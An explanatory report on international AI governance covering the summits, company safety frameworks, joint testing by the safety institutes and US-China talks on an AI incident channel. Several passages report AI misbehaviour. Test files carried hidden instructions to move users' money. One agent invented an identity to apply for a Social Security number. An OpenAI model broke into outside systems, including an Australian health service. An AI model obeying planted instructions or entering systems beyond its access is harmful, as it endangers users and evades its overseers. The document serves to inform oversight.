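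The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed its declaration. By 24 February it had 91 endorsers, including a few international organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

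Many governments could agree to the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) because it committed them to little. The declaration describes almost all of the summit's results as voluntary, from a charter on access to AI resources to a shared collection of testing tools. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. A short passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and appropriate policy frameworks. The American delegation could sign the declaration while its leader, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

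For many countries, the turn towards adoption was reasonable. A health ministry that cannot afford computers may care more about getting a useful model than about a model that might escape its developers' control. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes discussions held the same week as the summit, where many participants from the Global South said that safety meant first of all preventing harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. But in the New Delhi Declaration, governments dropped the extreme risks and did not mention these existing harms either.

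Governments returned to the older vocabulary in November 2026, in a joint declaration that Canada and the Netherlands both published. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. It also calls AI an unprecedented driver of progress. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems that summer, governments found it easier to write about risk than they had in February. The declaration is not legally binding.

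### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments, and four that joined later, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company was to explain in its framework how it tested for severe risks, what level of risk it would find intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

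By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. The one from Elon Musk's xAI was a draft, and xAI missed its own deadline for finishing it. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu were among the companies that had not published one.

In the most detailed study of the contents, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers from the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Some of the criteria are stricter than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But hardly any company stated the capability level at which it would stop developing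 a model, and that gap does concern the promise directly.

A framework can also seem strong but have little effect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information about the model only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise, which Google denied. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both written into their own rules the argument that if they hold back, someone else will go ahead anyway.

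Some companies, however, acted as the frameworks intend when they added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 because of their own test results. Overall, the evidence suggests that most of the large American developers kept the promise to publish. It is still unknown whether any of them would give up a valuable model because it had crossed a published limit. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 does not settle this question, because the company was responding to a fault in its containment.

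The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has tried to make companies' practices easier to compare. In 2023 it agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process after the city where it began. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer standard questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers without auditing them. Tanner and colleagues report that officials updated this reporting framework in May 2026. The G7's leaders met at Évian in June, had lunch with AI executives and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process.

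### How the institutes work together

Leaders agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes, which formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the institutes as technical organisations. The network cannot force companies to hand over models or members to accept each other's results.

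In December 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year. Members may have found measurement easier to agree on, since a government that dislikes regulation can still want accurate tests.

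The American government also has a competitive purpose. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight principles, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report how uncertain the result is, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. The members had not agreed on how much to disclose about a method that could help someone bring out a dangerous ability in an AI system.

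NAAIMES completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a July meeting in Seoul. It covers topics such as choosing a benchmark, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping records. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies outside evaluators as the intended readers and agents as the next priority. The Canadian institute proposed publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding material on weapons, hacking and ways around safeguards.

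### What the first two joint tests found

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to find out whether they would get the same results.

American, British and Singaporean teams at first got different results when they tested the same model on a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. The Americans scored it at 96.4 percent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporeans at 89.9, although all three had first shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When the teams compared their code and records, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number from the model's text. Singapore corrected its setup and got 96.2 percent. If a law had set a pass mark of 92 percent, the initial scores would have failed the model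 in Singapore and passed it in the other two countries because of a programming detail.

The gap on a reading test came instead from the instructions each team gave the model. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the passage, so it helps measure how readily a model invents one. The American score was 82.7, Singapore's was 77.5 and Britain's was 73.3. The Americans had spent extra time refining their instructions and had again asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others gave basic instructions. Neither approach was a mistake, since the Americans measured what the model could do with help and the others were closer to measuring what an ordinary user would see. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the right choice depends on the purpose of the test.

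The third test covered fourteen languages, and the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. That result shaped the second exercise, which Singapore led in February 2025. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

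On average, native speakers judged 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Unexpectedly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages.

The institutes also had a third model judge the answers, because paying people to read millions of them would be too expensive. The judge and the human readers disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15 percent of the Telugu and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In another case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample needed, then mentioned legal and ethical considerations and suggested asking a professional. The judge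 found this answer acceptable, but the human reader did not.

People had trouble too. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies as Hong Kong immigrants in Canada might. It also found that some prompts about misuse no longer made sense under Canadian law. Few people read the replies in each language, and the published results come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

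### Testing agents

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the network published its third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The United States did not take part. One half of the exercise, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

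*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 percent. The failures reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent might therefore pass more of these tests without being any safer, or it might succeed at frauds that these agents bungled.

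Human readers sometimes disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The two judge models disagreed with the humans on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks, and were usually more lenient. For example, they classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

Some agents also noticed that the tests were artificial. One made up an identity and applied for a US Social Security number, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. It is hard to know what it would have done if it had believed the form was real.

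The other half of the exercise tested hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU each ran two open models on two standard sets of problems and changed one setting at a time. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Making answers more random lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. The agents also met faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, and an institute that overlooked such faults could judge a dangerous model harmless. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* acknowledges that the scores may be too low because of these faults.

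The institutes did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's record and found that those leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated others and marked the Kiswahili answers, but Singapore ran the tasks. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running a model in any exercise either, so wealth does not fully explain who did which work. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, is not a member, and Kenya, whose staff were best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, had no control over the scoring tools.

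Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, although Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart have since jointly tested whether agents leak data. None of the three network reports describes testing a model before its release, and governments instead get early access through separate agreements. CAISI had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A presidential order in June invited developers to give the American government up to 30 days' access before release, but Tanner and colleagues note that the order's link to CAISI's testing is unclear.

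### A network without China

China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations but does not belong to the network. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese experts have worked with staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes on the Singapore Consensus. These contacts let people compare ideas, but they do not give any institute the right to test a Chinese company's model before release, or give China a say in the network's methods.

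The leading Chinese models are open-weight, so members can test them without anyone's permission, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. But this testing happens after release, when anyone else can download the model too, so finding a weakness mostly serves to warn others. If an institute found the weakness before release, the developer could still repair it.

It makes sense to keep rivals out of some tests, because a precise test of hacking ability helps anyone trying to build that ability. This reason does not apply to rules about record-keeping or the scoring of arithmetic, which the network publishes anyway. But the United States, which says it joined the network to counter China's influence, would have to invite China, and China may not want to join a network that the United States founded. The World Internet Conference report calls for a system centred on the United Nations.

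In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched a separate initiative in Geneva, inviting organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing resources, according to Tanner and colleagues. If it succeeds, there could be two sets of testing methods and scores. Even when three friendly institutes met every week, their scores on school arithmetic differed by more than six points before they compared their code. American and Chinese testers would have much less chance to find out why their results disagreed.

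### The Council of Europe convention

Only one international treaty deals specifically with AI across many uses. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. The treaty binds a state only if the state ratifies it. It needs five ratifications to come into force, including three from Council of Europe members, and was not in force at the start of 2026.

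States that ratify the treaty must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks repeatedly, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and consider whether to ban certain uses. For example, if a welfare agency's system wrongly accuses a family of fraud, the family should be able to learn enough about the decision to contest it.

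The convention's first large gap is its treatment of companies. It applies fully to public authorities and to private firms working for them. For other firms, a state can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose. This compromise helped keep the United States in the negotiations, since American officials had resisted binding the private sector. It also means that two countries that ratify the treaty can treat the same company very differently.

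The second gap is that states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though they should still respect international law, and the convention does not cover national defence. The rules would apply to a police force that uses face recognition to look for shoplifters, but a state could exempt an intelligence service that uses it to look for spies. ChatBIT would fall outside the rules because they exclude defence.

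Research on systems not yet available to outside users is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. This exemption leaves out much of what worries researchers who study loss of control, because a dangerous model may first cause trouble inside the company training it. The negotiators were writing a human rights treaty, so the gap is more a reason not to rely on it for safety than a fault in the treaty itself.

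No court enforces the convention. Each state must set up its own oversight and report to a conference of the member states. This is weaker than arms control, where inspectors may visit, but ordinary for human rights agreements. Citizens can also cite the convention against their own government, whereas a declaration gives them almost nothing to cite.

### Geneva, Shanghai and Washington

In the summer of 2026 three other projects competed for governments' attention. The broadest was the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, scientists and campaigners. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers had received, governments put capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is probably because each group focused on what it would have to answer for. A minister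 whose country has no computing power must explain this to voters long before anyone asks about rogue agents.

The American delegate in Geneva, an adviser to the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the rules, while others found it abstract. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. By November the Dialogue's new co-chairs were preparing for that session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

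Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and it would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, including few African countries and no Western ones. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries develop their own AI and catch up with richer ones. Speakers quoted anonymously by Tanner and colleagues thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and said China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Still, governments that want computing power and training may find an offer of help more useful than another statement on catastrophic risk.

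The American project, Pax Silica, is mainly about supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals and other materials that AI depends on. Ten partners, including Germany, Argentina and the EU, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Its declaration is not binding either. The first project Pax Silica plans to fund is a system for tracking and speeding up shipments, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

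Pax Silica may influence safety through access to models, though safety is not its purpose. The American government had held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and many of the signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep getting American frontier models. A country that depends on the United States for its models will hesitate to impose safety rules that the American government opposes. A country that depends on Chinese open-weight models is freer to set such rules, but it has to do its own safety work.

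### Choosing among forums

There is a case for having many forums. Ten institutes can compare test results without waiting for 193 governments, and a country left out of one body can argue its case in another. Participants in the discussions that Tewari and Hickok describe pointed to cybersecurity, where over decades governments and companies developed common ways of classifying flaws and a habit of warning one another, without a single body in charge.

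The objection is that governments can choose the least demanding forum. Suppose an interior ministry wants to use AI for policing. If its country ratifies the Council of Europe convention, the ministry will have to assess the risks to people's rights and allow complaints. If the country joins only the Chinese-led organisation, it may get technical help without these duties, and its officials can still truthfully say that they take part in international cooperation on AI.

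There is little evidence so far that governments choose forums for this reason, partly because few forums require anything a government would want to avoid. The more visible problem is that texts tend to weaken as more countries sign them. The 28 countries at Bletchley agreed to mention catastrophic harm, while the far larger group in New Delhi did not mention risk. The number of countries cannot be the whole explanation, because the hosts had different priorities and the American government had changed in between. But a host who wants every major power to sign has to remove anything one of them would reject.

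Having so many forums also favours countries with many diplomats. The G7 summit, the Pax Silica summit, the Geneva meetings and the Shanghai conference all took place within about six weeks. The United States could send a separate team to each, but a small country with three officials who understand AI had to decide which to miss. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in the discussion also feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together push countries into two camps.

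Common definitions would reduce the damage. If every forum used the same description of an AI incident, a government could still join the weakest forum, but its incident reports would be comparable with those of other governments. Officials working on the G7 framework have been encouraging companies to use the OECD's classification of incidents, and New York and California have coordinated their own definitions. This work is slow and gets little publicity, but it does not require the United States and China to join the same organisation.

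### What the bodies delivered

The safety institutes are probably the most useful result of the summits. Britain and the United States both announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and governments now employ people who can test a frontier model themselves instead of relying on its developer. Those people learned from the joint exercises how easily their tests go wrong. The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report.

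The Seoul commitments were weakly enforced, but they still helped later regulation, because companies that had already written a safety framework had less reason to say that such rules were unworkable. California's SB 53 turned a similar promise into a legal duty. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to a million dollars for a violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a comparable commitment for developers of the most capable models. A Chinese developer with no business in California or Europe is free to ignore both.

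No international body can inspect a training run, require a developer to report an accident or check whether a government has kept its commitments. Tewari and Hickok likewise note that there is no general safety treaty and no independent institution to judge compliance. Bringing the United States and China into the same forum would not be enough to fill this gap, since both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which did not bind them to anything. The proposal that came closest to creating a duty between rivals was a system for alerting each other to dangerous AI incidents, which the two countries were discussing between themselves.

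## Official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks in California. The two governments gave separate accounts of the meeting. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither government announced an agreement or a second meeting.

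In Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need for people to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had never said this together. Neither president gave up anything he is known to have wanted, and the statement covers only the final decision. Under this wording, a president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still be in control, even if the warning was false.

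### From Beijing to New York

Biden left office two months later, and the official talks lapsed. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic released Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials in both countries. Chow reports that the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety after the summit, but gave few details. According to Lim and Kok, the governments had discussed the idea but not formalised it. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that both claimed stability but meant different things by it, with Washington emphasising practical deals and Beijing a doctrine for the whole relationship.

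Each side could also believe that the other needed the talks more. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the AI dialogue was now in place and the two sides might meet again in two months. He also said the United States had proposed the alert system for dangerous AI incidents, but did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

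Diplomats and security officials had held the Geneva talks, but economic officials were now in charge. One advantage is that Bessent and He Lifeng both have direct access to their presidents. But the arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs and farm exports, so a trade dispute could end the safety talks too. Bessent was also hardly neutral. Less than two weeks earlier, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

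### The Washington summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi did not seem to agree. At the White House, he spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

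Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the presidents had ended their summit without a formal AI agreement. The next day, both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the American one on all these points. China's foreign ministry added that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

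The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry still called it an AI dialogue. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, while the Trump administration uses it for advanced AI in general. Neither government has published a definition. An official who took the American term literally could refuse to report any incident so far, because none is known to have involved a superintelligent system.

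Trump soon made clear that he thought he had agreed to little. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The same day, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump's remark does not contradict the September agreement, since a warning line does not limit what companies may build.

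### How an alert would travel

No text of the agreement on the incident channel is public. The table lists what officials have said about each step and what they have left out.

| Step | What officials have said | What they have not made public |
|---|---|---|
| An incident happens | It must be serious and involve one country's advanced models | What counts as serious, and whether military systems or narrowly avoided accidents qualify |
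| The government finds out | Nothing | Whether companies must report incidents for this purpose, and how quickly |
| The government sends an alert | Either side can notify the other directly and swiftly | Which office sends it, by what deadline and with what details |
| The other government receives it | Nothing | Which office receives it, and whether someone is always on duty |
| Both governments respond | Nothing definite | Whether the receiver must reply, and whether either side must help investigate or hold off retaliation |

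Officials were supposed to discuss procedures in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the gaps remained two days before the leaders met there.

The channel might cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 if the victim were a Chinese company. A cross-border incident has already occurred. OpenAI said that in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

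If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese defenders would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might well have suspected American intelligence. With a working channel, OpenAI would have told the US government, and an American official would have told a Chinese counterpart which systems the model had entered, when the intrusion had started, that nobody had ordered it, and that the company had stopped it. The Chinese official could then have checked this against the ministry's records before anyone decided to retaliate.

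But an American spy agency caught in the act would have every reason to send the same message. An alert is more believable when it helps the recipient, for example by listing every computer the model accessed so that the ministry can clean them. However, a detailed account may reveal how the model got in. The Brookings scholar Kyle Chan suggests that cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust may hinder even that. Christopher LaRoche, writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks the two countries must first agree on which incidents deserve a warning and how to respond.

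A government also cannot warn another about an accident it doesn't know about. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A break-in that injures nobody may not count as a critical safety incident. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The Chinese government might therefore learn of an American company's accident on a Chinese network before the US government does.

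### Unanswered calls

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the scene were only going to investigate. An AI alert would likewise explain an alarming event before the other side reached its own conclusions. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. From 1988 they ran centres, staffed day and night, for exchanging such notices.

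Washington and Beijing have had their own hotlines since 1998, with much worse results. In May 1999, American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards, and that President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and for hours nobody in Beijing took the American ambassador's calls. The two defence ministries opened a hotline in 2008, but when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to the American defence secretary. The Chinese ministry blamed Washington for failing to create the right atmosphere.

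The telephones worked in all these cases. Chinese leaders may have wanted to settle their position before speaking, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger. A new channel will have the same weakness if it depends on a senior official choosing to answer. It would be more reliable if junior staff could accept a written alert and confirm receipt without discussing who was to blame. Beijing would also have a stronger reason to answer than in 1999, when the bombs had already fallen on Belgrade, because an AI agent might still be active inside a Chinese network.

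### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

In New York on 10 November, Bessent predicted that at the next meeting the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue had not listed these subjects.

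Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Neither government has published a joint text on AI from the meeting, so what is known comes from separate statements.

Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but said they had not discussed what that meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented this as an agreement to establish guardrails. However, Trump described a shared opinion, and no specific guardrail has been made public.

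Xi called on the two countries to coordinate, prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, but it described no specific safety mechanism. Trump told the assembled leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He could reject global rules and still accept a few with China without contradicting himself, but he has not named any.

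Bessent made the most specific claim on 20 November. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much weaker rule. Warships of both countries carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. If such a gun used AI, the first rule might forbid it from firing automatically, but the second probably would not.

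Either version would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker requirement than "in control". An officer who approves a list of fifty targets in a minute, without time to examine any, is involved in the decision but not in control of it. Until Beijing confirms the agreement in its own words, the only evidence for it is one American official's account.

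### The missing November round

Both governments had promised another round of AI talks in November. Two days before the leaders met, they had not announced a date. As of 5 December, neither government is known to have reported a separate round or published any result. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may be counting the leaders' conversation as the round. There is also no public sign that the exchange on testing methods Bessent expected has taken place, or that the incident channel is ready to use.

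Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen, they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could give the AI talks a fixed schedule if both sides include them.

### Chips, checks and companies

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, which he called second-tier, was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could still buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips.

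He also argued that the rule on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible, since a promise to keep people involved does not depend on who has more chips, but the argument is harder to apply to the rest of the agenda. Bessent himself called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Such remarks add to existing Chinese suspicion of American safety proposals.

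The leaders met despite the new restrictions, so chip controls do not make talks impossible. They are more likely to limit what the talks can cover. A joint slowdown would require chip inspections, and China has little reason to accept them from a government that is trying to keep Chinese data centres short of chips. The chips will also be harder for outsiders to count if Chinese companies replace Nvidia's products with their own.

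Neither government has described how it would check that the other is keeping its promises. A rule on human involvement is especially hard to check from outside, because the same drone can attack with or without an officer's approval, depending on its software. Use of the incident channel is also hard to check, because if a government failed to report an accident, no one would notice unless the victims traced the intrusion themselves.

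AI companies have no announced role in the channel, although their engineers will usually be the first to know that a model has escaped. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at a research school in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. Involving companies would also create a new problem, because a company may hesitate to tell the US government about an embarrassing accident if it expects the government to pass the details to China, where it has competitors.

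### Opening or little change

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the alert system could become the first US-Chinese arrangement made specifically for AI crises. He says the two countries need only accept that both are vulnerable, and don't have to trust each other first. He wants them to name contacts, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level and military contacts could make relations more stable than friendship between two leaders can. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, called the September talks a success because both sides promised to continue, but he expects substantive progress only after trust has grown.

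Some Americans support talks for the less friendly reason that they can offer insight into China's vulnerabilities. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, suggested in July that this insight could even help the United States exploit those vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say little.

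Harjani agrees with Sun that the alert system is an easily achievable confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without requiring trust. But he doubts the two governments will use it well, and expects that "little will change" in their competition. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could test even the present calm.

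The optimists and Harjani disagree less than they seem to, because they are judging the channel by different standards. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without slowing AI development. Given the record since 1999, Harjani's doubt about its use is the more serious objection. The two governments could easily begin to test this by sending one alert about an invented accident and timing the reply. American and Soviet operators sent each other test messages every hour to make sure that their hotline worked.
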